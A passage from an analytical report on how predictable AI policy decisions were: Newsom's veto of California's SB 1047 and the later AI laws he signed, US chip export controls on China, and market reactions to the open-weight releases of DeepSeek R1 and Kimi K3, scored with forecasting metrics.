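If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing threshold.

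### Two deadlines with opposite defaults

Neither the legislature nor Newsom could put off the decision by doing nothing. The bill would have died if legislators had not acted by August 31, and once it reached Newsom, it would have become law without his signature if he had not acted by September 30.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Newsom's decision was effectively final because the Assembly vote fell six short of that threshold and the legislature had not overridden any governor since 1979.

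Knowing the deadlines wasn't enough to predict the exact day of the veto. Newsom received the bill on September 9, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, so he could have acted at any time in the next three weeks. He vetoed it on a Sunday, the day before the deadline.

### Forecasts of the veto

Soon after the bill passed, traders thought a veto was about as likely as not. By September 20, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, a 17% chance of a signature and a 6% chance that Newsom would let the deadline pass. Either of the last two would make the bill law, so its combined chance of becoming law was 23%. The table scores the forecasts as if each were a single probability.

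| Forecast | Chance of becoming law | Brier score | Surprise at the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for bills that reach Newsom | 85% | 0.72 | 2.7 bits |
| Traders soon after passage | about 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 bit |
| Metaculus, average from August 6 | about 43% | 0.18 | 0.8 bits |
| Manifold, main market, September 20 | 26% | 0.07 | 0.4 bits |
| Manifold, three-way market, September 20 | 23% | 0.05 | 0.4 bits |

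The Metaculus figure is reconstructed from an average score. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) had 118 forecasters and an average baseline score of 19.9. For a yes-or-no question, that score is $100(1 + \log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual outcome. A steady 57% chance that the bill would fail would have earned the same score. The crowd may have been much more confident in some weeks than in others, and in August it also had to allow for the legislature rejecting the bill. Its final forecast of a 1% chance of enactment may only reflect news of the veto, because the question stayed open until the following day.

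Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047*, traded at 23% on September 20, and its rules caused some confusion. A YES resolution required the governor's signature, so a trader who took the rules literally and accepted the three-way market's odds should have paid only 17%. One trader who had bet heavily against the bill called the position mostly an emotional hedge, meaning the winnings would be some consolation if Newsom vetoed it. Such bets can push a price away from what traders believe.

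The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Nvidia's shares made no major move on the Monday after the veto, and argued that this was incompatible with the bill being a serious threat to the AI industry. But if investors gave a veto the same odds as Manifold's traders did, they had already priced in most of its effect. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 4%, the veto would then have raised it by only about 0.9%, which is easy to miss in one day's trading. The lack of a major move is still evidence against a very large effect.

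### When to leave the base rate

Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills that reached him in 2024, or 15.7%, compared with a ten-year average of 15% (Micheli 2024, *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions*). Some forecasters asked why traders put the chance of SB 1047 being vetoed at about 50% when the base rate was so much lower.

Newsom vetoed the last bills of the 2024 session at almost the same rate as the earlier ones, so the date of his decision on SB 1047 was no reason to expect a veto. Two days before that decision, Jefferson Public Radio's *Gavin Newsom is vetoing 1 of every 5 bills. Here’s why* (2024) reported that he had vetoed 102 of about 560 bills since the session ended, or 18%, and had about 430 left. LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* (2024) reported a final count of 183 vetoes, which means he vetoed about 81 of the last 430 bills, or 19%.

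The fact that SB 1047 was about AI wasn't a good reason to expect a veto either. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) shows that Newsom was willing to sign many other AI bills. SB 1047 differed from them in who opposed it and in what Newsom had said.

A forecaster who starts at 15% needs evidence that is 5.7 times as common among vetoed bills as among signed ones to reach 50%, and 19 times as common to reach 77%. The multipliers below are invented to illustrate one way to get close to the market price.

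| Evidence | Multiplier for the odds of a veto | Chance of a veto so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 15% |
| Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill | 2 | 26% |
| Nancy Pelosi, a senior member of Newsom's own party, opposed it | 2.5 | 47% |
| Newsom publicly worried about its "chilling effect" | 4 | 78% |
| Polls showed strong public support | 0.8 | 74% |

Industry opposition should raise the estimated odds of a veto only modestly, because businesses object to many bills that governors sign. AI companies were also divided over SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill.

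Pelosi's opposition was more informative than the companies' because national leaders rarely intervene against a state bill from their own party, and Newsom was widely thought to have national ambitions. But if Pelosi opposed the bill partly because the companies did, a forecaster who gives full weight to both is counting some of the evidence twice.

Newsom's own remarks in mid-September deserve the most weight because the decision was his. They may explain why the odds of a veto rose from about 50% to 77%. Polls matter much less, since few voters were likely to choose a governor or president over this issue. That applies even to the poll whose wording was agreed between a pollster and a critic of the bill, which found 62% in favour and 25% against.

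Forecasters could make the same mistake with another of Wiener's bills, which would have required new cars to warn speeding drivers. A commenter on Manifold's *Will California require cars to warn drivers for excessive speeding?* (2024) cited the 15% veto rate and expected the bill to become law. Newsom vetoed it the same weekend as SB 1047. Courthouse News reported that Senate Republicans had urged him to veto it.

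The base rate is still useful despite the two contested bills. Giving every 2024 bill a 15% chance of a veto would have produced an average Brier score of 0.13, about half the score from giving each one 50% (lower is better). A forecaster needs specific reasons to depart from the base rate, and there were none for most of the 1,206 bills.

### How each side used the calendar

The earliest influence on the bill came long before any deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* recounts that someone asked the author's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out what to say in the car on the way to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking about how to help. The account doesn't show how much the conversation mattered, but it took almost no effort and happened before any of the bill's content was decided.

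Both sides could still change the bill's text until late August. LegiScan lists amended versions from June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22, so two came in the last two weeks of the session. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes changes that addressed open-source developers' concerns. One set a $10 million threshold for regulating modified versions of a model. Others limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer", so a company would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

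After the legislature adjourned, people could still try to persuade Newsom in the month before September 30, but they could no longer change the bill. He had to accept or reject all of it. An opponent who disliked only the audits had to ask him to veto the whole bill, and supporters could no longer offer concessions in return for his signature.

The bill's supporters emphasized how many people backed it, including more than 70 academic researchers and over 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Its sponsors also said that over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 people signed a petition. The opponents were fewer but included some of California's most important companies. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called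 the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide.

### What moved Newsom

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions. Finally, he said it wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI was developing.

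Like the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill that argued it would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024), Newsom warned about curtailing innovation. But he rejected one of OpenAI's main arguments, that such rules should come from the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act. His complaint about smaller models also suggested broader regulation, which few of the bill's opponents wanted.

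Many supporters didn't believe the stated reasons. Mowshowitz argued that a more comprehensive bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms can be consistent, since a bill can cover too few models and too many uses. Still, a politician who had decided on a veto for other reasons could have written the same veto message.

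No public evidence shows that any particular letter, call or meeting changed Newsom's mind. He may have been reluctant to sign the bill even without the opponents' campaign. The supporters' campaign failed to get the bill signed but may have affected what came next. On the day of the veto, Newsom recruited AI experts to help the state develop rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A commenter on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* thought he was trying to please both camps by giving one the veto and the other a promise to take the risks seriously. If so, pressure from supporters may have made the promise more valuable to him.

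### SB 53

The experts published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote their recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it relied on transparency to make developers safer and more accountable. SB 53 requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). The companies must also report critical safety incidents. The bill dropped SB 1047's requirements for annual audits and a way to shut models down.

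Wiener again worked to a known schedule. In late August, he was negotiating with technology companies before a committee vote while trying to win over Newsom, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). He could still trade changes in the text for support then. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom had until October 12 to decide and signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

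Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% in late January and 47% in early June, for Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.28, about the same as a 50% forecast would earn. Those prices reflected both the chance that the legislature would pass a bill and the chance that the governor would sign it. If traders gave Newsom an 85% chance of signing such a bill, a price of 51% implies that they saw a 60% chance of one reaching him. The market had only about a dozen traders, so its prices are weak evidence of what informed outsiders believed.

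A better forecast was possible once SB 53 had passed the legislature. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* judged it more likely than SB 1047 to become law, because it required only transparency and followed the advice of the governor's own experts. The newsletter didn't give a probability. A forecast of 85%, the ordinary base rate for all bills, would have had a Brier score of 0.02. That base rate is generous, because Newsom vetoed 13.4% of all bills in 2025, according to Capitol Weekly, but about a quarter of the AI bills that reached him, judging by MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). A forecast of about 75%, based on the AI bills, would have scored about 0.06.

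Bringing back a failed bill was also risky. CalMatters found that in 2025 Newsom vetoed six bills that he had vetoed before. Weakening a bill didn't guarantee success either. Wiener's speeding bill originally required a device to stop cars from going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit, and Newsom vetoed it even after Wiener had reduced this to a warning. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but it was also based on advice that Newsom had asked for, which may have mattered more.

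### SB 813 and AB 1405

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 sets out how the state will approve organisations to assess AI systems. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

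Outsiders had plenty of notice of both bills. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization had analysed AB 1405 by July 2025 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025). McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new commission to write safety standards, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency and makes the framework voluntary. Someone who correctly predicted in January that the bill would become law could still have prepared for provisions that the final law doesn't contain.

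Neither bill seems to have had a public numerical forecast. Slides on SB 813 from a 2026 reading group, AI Among Humans, describe the governor's stage of the process as "very predictable" and say that most bills die earlier, in committee. That is a reasonable guide for an ordinary bill. An 85% forecast that the governor would sign would have had a Brier score of 0.02 on each of these two bills, but the same approach would have failed badly on SB 1047, which he vetoed.

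OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it supported both 2026 bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the bills because it feared a separate set of rules for California. With less opposition from the leading AI companies, a forecaster had less reason to depart from the base rate. Newsom signed the bills three weeks before his deadline, whereas he had vetoed SB 1047 one day before the deadline.

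### How useful the veto message was

Newsom's objection to rules based on a model's size was a poor guide to what he would sign. He signed SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful and expensive models, identified in the Assembly's analysis by their extraordinarily high use of computing power. Someone who took his veto message literally might have expected him to veto SB 53, and might have spent 2025 drafting a law for smaller models or high-risk uses.

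Newsom's call for rules based on evidence and expert advice was a much better guide to what he later signed. SB 53 put his experts' recommendations into law. SB 813 also implements one of their main proposals, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). By June 2025, an outside group could see from the experts' report what kind of bill Newsom would find hard to reject, and it had about three months to help shape one before the session ended.

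That reading is easier to choose in hindsight. In September 2024, nobody knew what the experts would recommend, and governors sometimes appoint a panel to put off an issue. Other explanations for the signatures are plausible. Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law, some companies had changed their positions, and Wiener might have written a narrower bill after any veto.

Supporters gained this greater predictability by asking for less. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from 2026. The 2026 laws create a voluntary system of assessments and a registry that may not open until 2029. They make outside checks easier to require later, but don't require every frontier developer to hire an auditor.

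Newsom's record will soon be much less useful to forecasters because he leaves office in January 2027. His successor will have the same 30 days to consider bills at the end of a session, but forecasters will have no veto record to start from. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that Newsom has left open the possibility of calling a special legislative session on AI before he leaves, which would have no fixed date until he called it.

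## United States controls on AI chip exports to China

The United States government can restrict exports of AI chips without a vote in Congress or a public hearing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and handles licence applications, and the president can overrule it. Since October 2022, two administrations have made at least eight major decisions about which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy or use. The table shows how well outsiders anticipated each one, based mostly on press reports and share prices. These sources rarely give probabilities, so the entries are judgements and can't be converted to Brier scores.

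| Decision | Direction | Date | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Expected | Month known | Partly known |
| October 2023: tighter limits | Expected | Month known | Partly known |
| January 2025: worldwide "diffusion" rule | Expected | Likely before January 20 | Partly leaked |
| April 2025: licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Expected, then doubted | Surprise | Cost to Nvidia was a surprise |
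| May 2025: withdrawal of the diffusion rule | Expected | Likely before May 15 | Replacement unknown |
| July 2025: return of H20 sales | Surprise to many | Surprise | Unclear at first |
| December 2025: approval of H200 sales | Thought possible | Surprise | Published five weeks later |
| November 2026: limits on remote access | Expected by specialists | Surprise | Partly known from a bill |

### From the 2022 rules to the diffusion rule

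The October 2022 rules began as private letters. In late August, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia disclosed this on August 31, and its shares fell 7.7% the next day. On September 11, Reuters reported that the administration planned to publish broader rules in October, based partly on letters it had sent to companies. Readers of that report had nearly four weeks' notice of the general content but didn't know the exact date or the final thresholds.

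Nvidia's shares fell another 8% on October 7, the day BIS released the rules, but much of that fall had other causes. The US stock market also fell that day after a jobs report, and Nvidia's rival AMD had warned of weak sales the evening before.

The 2022 limits applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its best chips and sold those versions to China. On October 17, 2023, BIS removed connection speed from the test, which brought those versions under the limits. The press had been reporting since late June that officials were considering tighter limits, and two weeks before the announcement Reuters reported that US officials had told China to expect an update in October. Nvidia's shares still fell 4.7% after the announcement. The rules were due to take effect after 30 days, but on October 23 officials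 told Nvidia that its licence requirements applied immediately.

BIS issued the diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with broad exemptions for 18 close partners and caps for most other countries. Much of the rule had leaked, and Nvidia criticized it before publication. Companies had until May 15 to comply, so the Trump administration had a good reason to decide what to do about the rule before then. On May 13, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

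A forecaster could have used the calendar to narrow down both dates, but would also have had to define "withdrawn". BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Who knew about the H20 restriction

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits, and analysts estimated that the company shipped $12 billion worth of the chips to China in 2024 (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). Outsiders could see that the H20 was at risk of being restricted, because officials had already tightened the rules once after Nvidia built chips that complied with them. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed policymakers in Washington, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley jointly called for controls on the H20.

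By early April, chip industry insiders widely expected the restriction, and officials were ready to impose it within days, according to *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025). Chinese technology companies had prepared by buying $16 billion worth of H20s in three months. Over the next two weeks, the status of the restriction became much less clear.

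| Date in 2025 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| April 4 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club | The press, within days |
| April 9 | NPR reported that the White House had put the H20 restriction on hold | Everyone |
| April 9 | Officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence | Nvidia |
| April 14 | Officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely | Nvidia |
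| April 15, after the market closed | Nvidia disclosed the requirement and a $5.5 billion charge | Investors and customers |
| April 16 | Nvidia's shares closed down 6.9% | Everyone |

NPR reported on April 9 that the dinner took place the previous Friday. According to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nvidia itself gave April 9 as the date of the first notice. Quartz's dates, April 9 for the dinner and April 14 for the notice, therefore appear to be wrong.

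So on the same day, the press learned that the restriction was on hold and Nvidia learned that it applied. Feng and Allyn had two sources who knew about the plan, and one of them said that the White House changed course after Nvidia promised new investment in American data centres. There are at least three ways to reconcile this with the notice to Nvidia:

- The administration may have shelved the plan and then revived it. Trump was sharply raising tariffs on Chinese goods that week, so he may have had less reason to hold back.
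- It may have shelved a published rule but used a letter to Nvidia instead, as officials had done in 2022. Feng and Allyn reported that a staff shortage was slowing BIS's work on regulations, and a letter needs less work. However, their sources understood the pause to mean that H20 sales would continue.
- The sources may have known what one part of the government had decided but not what another part was doing.

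Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way, a forecaster who trusted the report would have made a worse prediction. If someone gave the restriction an 80% chance and then divided the odds by ten after reading that it was on hold, their new forecast would be 29%. Their surprise when Nvidia disclosed the restriction would rise from 0.3 bits to 1.8. The report surprised many people in the industry, according to Fortune (2025), so some of them probably revised their expectations in this way.

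Investors learned of the decision six days after officials notified Nvidia, so outsiders had no lead time. Potkin and Mo report in *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* that the company didn't warn some of its biggest Chinese customers, and that major cloud companies still expected deliveries by the end of the year. These customers had anticipated the direction of the decision and stockpiled chips, but they didn't know when deliveries would stop.

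### How surprised were investors?

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote on April 16 that they had expected the ban but not the size of Nvidia's charge, according to Quartz. Other analysts told Lim they weren't surprised. Nvidia's share price suggests many investors had still hoped there would be no ban.

Nvidia's sales and share price give a rough estimate of how likely investors had thought the ban was. Customers with billing addresses in China provided 13% of its revenue. If losing all of that business would have cut the share price by 13%, the 6.9% fall implies that investors had thought the ban about 50% likely. But the Nasdaq also fell by more than 2% that day. If the wider market accounted for 3 points of Nvidia's fall, the implied probability rises to about 73%.

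Both figures are uncertain. Nvidia is a large part of the Nasdaq, so the ban caused some of the index's fall. Some of Nvidia's Chinese revenue also came from other products. The after-hours price partly avoids the first problem, because Nvidia's shares had already fallen 6% to 7% on Tuesday evening, before most other shares could respond in normal trading.

The charge was too small to explain the fall. Nvidia was worth about $2.7 trillion, so a 6.9% fall was a loss of roughly $190 billion, more than 30 times the charge. Investors were probably more worried about lost future sales and further restrictions.

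### The New York Fed study

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, covers a much larger set of export decisions. BIS keeps lists of foreign organisations that American firms can't freely supply. The researchers collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to three of these lists, then used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. This gave 250 events affecting the shares of 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

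Their event study covered the period from 10 trading days before each announcement to 20 days after, with an estimation window from 150 to 50 days before. They left out suppliers whose stolen trade secrets had led to a listing, because news of the theft could itself have lowered the share price.

Suppliers' average abnormal return over the 20 days after the announcement was −2.5%, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. Most of the loss came within the first few days. In the ten days before the announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.6% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to +0.3%).

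The study therefore found no clear sign that investors anticipated the listings in the two weeks before the announcement, but it can't rule out some leakage. The total abnormal fall from the start of the window to two days after the announcement was 2.7%. Based on the point estimate, about a fifth of that fall came before the announcement, though the interval allows for as much as about half. As in the studies of AI releases, the window also excludes the effect of expectations that investors formed earlier, so the 2.5% may understate the full cost of a listing.

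These results describe listings of particular companies, which a committee of officials decides in private. They don't show how well investors anticipated the chip rules, which the press often reported weeks ahead. But they suggest that suppliers treated one listing as a warning of more. After BIS listed one of their Chinese customers, American suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with other Chinese customers that weren't on the lists.

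### The H20 reversal and the opening to the H200

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, 2025. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised licences for the H20, according to Quartz's *Jensen Huang walked into the White House*. The restriction had lasted 96 days. The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025) called the change an "amazing reversal".

At least one analyst, Marc Einstein of Counterpoint Research, foresaw how the restriction might be reversed. Lim quoted him on April 16 as saying that chip controls would probably be part of any trade deal between the United States and China. When the United States reversed the restriction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. Einstein's forecast depended on a deal and gave no date, but it was more useful than assuming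 that an "indefinite" restriction would last.

Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news, so investors apparently hadn't been counting on a reversal that week. The rise was smaller than the 6.9% fall in April, but the company was by then worth about $4 trillion, so the gain was roughly $160 billion, compared with the $190 billion loss in April.

By late November 2025, the press was reporting that officials were considering allowing exports of a more powerful chip, the H200. Huang met separately with Trump and Republican senators on December 3, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025). Trump announced his approval on December 8, but BIS didn't publish the terms until January. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the main terms. Officials would consider each application separately,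 sales to China couldn't exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

Unusually, outsiders knew the direction of the policy during those five weeks and could still try to influence its conditions, although there was no formal comment period.

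To sell H200s in China, Nvidia needed approval from Beijing as well as Washington. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and admitted the first H200s only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Someone who correctly predicted Trump's approval could still have been badly wrong about how many chips would reach China by the following summer.

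### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026, BIS moved to restrict this with a rule that requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a China-based company more computing power than about 760 H200 chips provide. The rule also requires licences for shipments of some advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres already providing access above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

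Specialists had reasons to expect a rule like this. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access, and National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited". But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised companies that renting out computing power wasn't subject to export rules. BIS had also supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that Congress had to act first.

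The rule's date was harder to predict. Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and he had put off tougher chip limits, according to media reports relayed by Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He told reporters it would be unwise to insult China just before arriving. On November 15, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that observers thought big changes were unlikely. The rule came out around then, and Trump left for Asia on November 16.

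A scandal at Nvidia may have triggered the rule. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Disagreement within the government may have mattered as much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia exports. In an unusual step, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

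BIS dated its announcement November 15, most reports say November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company was no longer shipping H200s or related chips to China, although the US government still allowed the sales and they had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. She didn't explain why. The US still barred sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, but Trump suggested that he might allow them in two or three years.

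### Which outsiders had influence

Nvidia had the best access to the president, and two decisions it wanted came within a week of a meeting between Huang and Trump. A New York Times extract on OODA Loop reports that Huang told Trump in July that the United States was making a serious mistake by leaving the Chinese market to local rivals. But Huang said "I don't think I changed his mind," according to Windows Central.

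The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies ask for meetings when they know a decision is close. Huang also travelled with Trump and saw him on other occasions that didn't lead to a favourable decision. The April dinner may have won Nvidia a pause, but officials imposed the restriction five days later. On April 14, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States, and officials told the company the same day that the H20 restriction would be indefinite. Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips also failed. Access seems to have helped Nvidia most when Trump had his own reasons to make a deal with China.

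About two months after their joint call, Warren and Hawley got the restriction they had asked for, but it lasted only 96 days. Feng and Allyn's sources said the plan had been in development for months, so the senators may have strengthened an existing plan. Members of Congress could have had a more lasting effect by passing a law. The House bill on remote access hadn't become law when BIS issued its rule, but it gave officials a detailed proposal and showed that Congress would support it.

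Public comment had little chance of changing any of these decisions before they took effect. The rules of 2022, 2023 and January 2025 were interim final rules, which an agency issues before taking comments. The remote-access rule works the same way, with comments open until January 19, 2027. For the H20, officials published no rule to comment on. Comments can still shape the next version of a rule, and BIS responded to comments on the 2022 rules when it tightened them a year later.

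Unlike American campaigners, allied governments had authority over their own exporters. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines. Crosignani and colleagues note that China bought more of these machines after the United States restricted its own technology, and that the Dutch government limited the sales only years later, under heavy American pressure. The Dutch couldn't stop the American controls, but their delay made the controls less effective.

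China's government had the most leverage of any outside actor. It could block H200 imports whatever Washington decided, and threaten to cut off rare earths and other minerals. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* argued that Trump was Xi's "best option", because other parts of the administration were responsible for the latest restrictions.

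### Decisions that depend on one person

News reports before the 2022 and 2023 rules were broadly right about the direction of the rules and the month they would come out. Agencies have to write drafts and consult other departments, and people who see those drafts can talk to journalists. In April 2025, journalists also had well-placed sources, but an agency's plan was no longer a reliable guide to what would happen, because the president could stop or restart it within days.

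Trump's chip decisions were also easy to reverse. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, whereas the main limits from 2022 and 2023 were still in force in late 2026, with exceptions for particular chips. Decisions to put organisations on the lists that Crosignani and colleagues studied are much harder to reverse. The committee can add an organisation to the main list by majority vote, but must agree unanimously to remove one.

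Still, eight decisions are too few to separate the effect of personal control from everything else that changed in 2025. The diffusion rule came out of a long agency process but lasted only four months because a new president took office. The timing of the remote-access rule was hard to predict even though several departments were involved, probably in part because they disagreed.

An outside group also has to consider how long a success will last. To use invented numbers, suppose it can raise the chance of a favourable presidential decision by 30 percentage points, but expects the decision to last three months. Its expected gain is 0.9 months of the policy it wants. Raising the chance of an agency rule by only 10 points would be worth 3.6 months if the rule lasts three years. Easy access to a president can therefore be worth less than it seems, and it can also disappear, as it did for Nvidia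 when Huang resigned.

Frequent reversals give the losing side another chance, and some of the likely occasions are known in advance. Trump approved H200 exports less than six weeks after meeting Xi in South Korea, and the remote-access rule took effect on the day of their Shenzhen meeting. Outsiders can prepare for these meetings, even though they can't predict from them what Trump will decide. The next meeting after Shenzhen was the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

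## The open-weight releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese laboratories have released models close to the best American ones and let anyone download the weights. DeepSeek, a hedge fund affiliate, published its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Share prices fell sharply around both releases, although much of what investors reacted to in R1 had been public for weeks.

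### What outsiders could have known about R1

R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

The claimed cost of training worried investors most. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) traces the main figure, $5.576 million for the base model, to a technical report that DeepSeek published on December 27, 2024, so it was public 24 days before R1 came out. Estimates for American models were far higher, including $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and test runs, and analysts later doubted the company's claims. The cost of the extra training that taught the model to reason, about $294,000, appeared only in September 2025, so it can't have affected prices in January.

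DeepSeek had also released a preview, R1-Lite, in November 2024. The company claimed that the preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests and said an open version would follow. A forecaster could therefore have expected an open reasoning model from DeepSeek within months, but would have had little basis for predicting the week of its release.

### What outsiders could have known about Kimi K3

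The gaps between Moonshot's earlier releases gave a rough guide to K3's launch date. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) lists earlier Kimi models from September 4, 2025, January 27, 2026 and April 20, 2026. Those releases were 145 and 83 days apart, and adding these gaps to April 20 gives September 12 and July 12. K3 launched on July 16, four days after the earlier date. But Moonshot had also released a coding model, K2.7-Code, on June 12, according to Digital Applied (2026). Counting that model makes the gaps 145, 83 and 53 days, and K3 launched only 34 days after it.

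Another clue was the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where companies had an obvious reason to show new models. K3 launched just before it, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

Moonshot was likely to publish K3's weights, since it had already done so for K2, K2.6 and K2.7-Code. Laplace's rule applied to those three releases gives an 80% chance for K3. One reason for a lower estimate was that Moonshot stood to lose more revenue by publishing K3. IBTimes Australia's *Chinese Startup Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K3, World's Largest Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that K3 had the highest price of any major Chinese laboratory's model, and a company loses some revenue when others can host its model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes an incentive to publish. Moonshot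 had too little computing power to serve its customers, and publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines.

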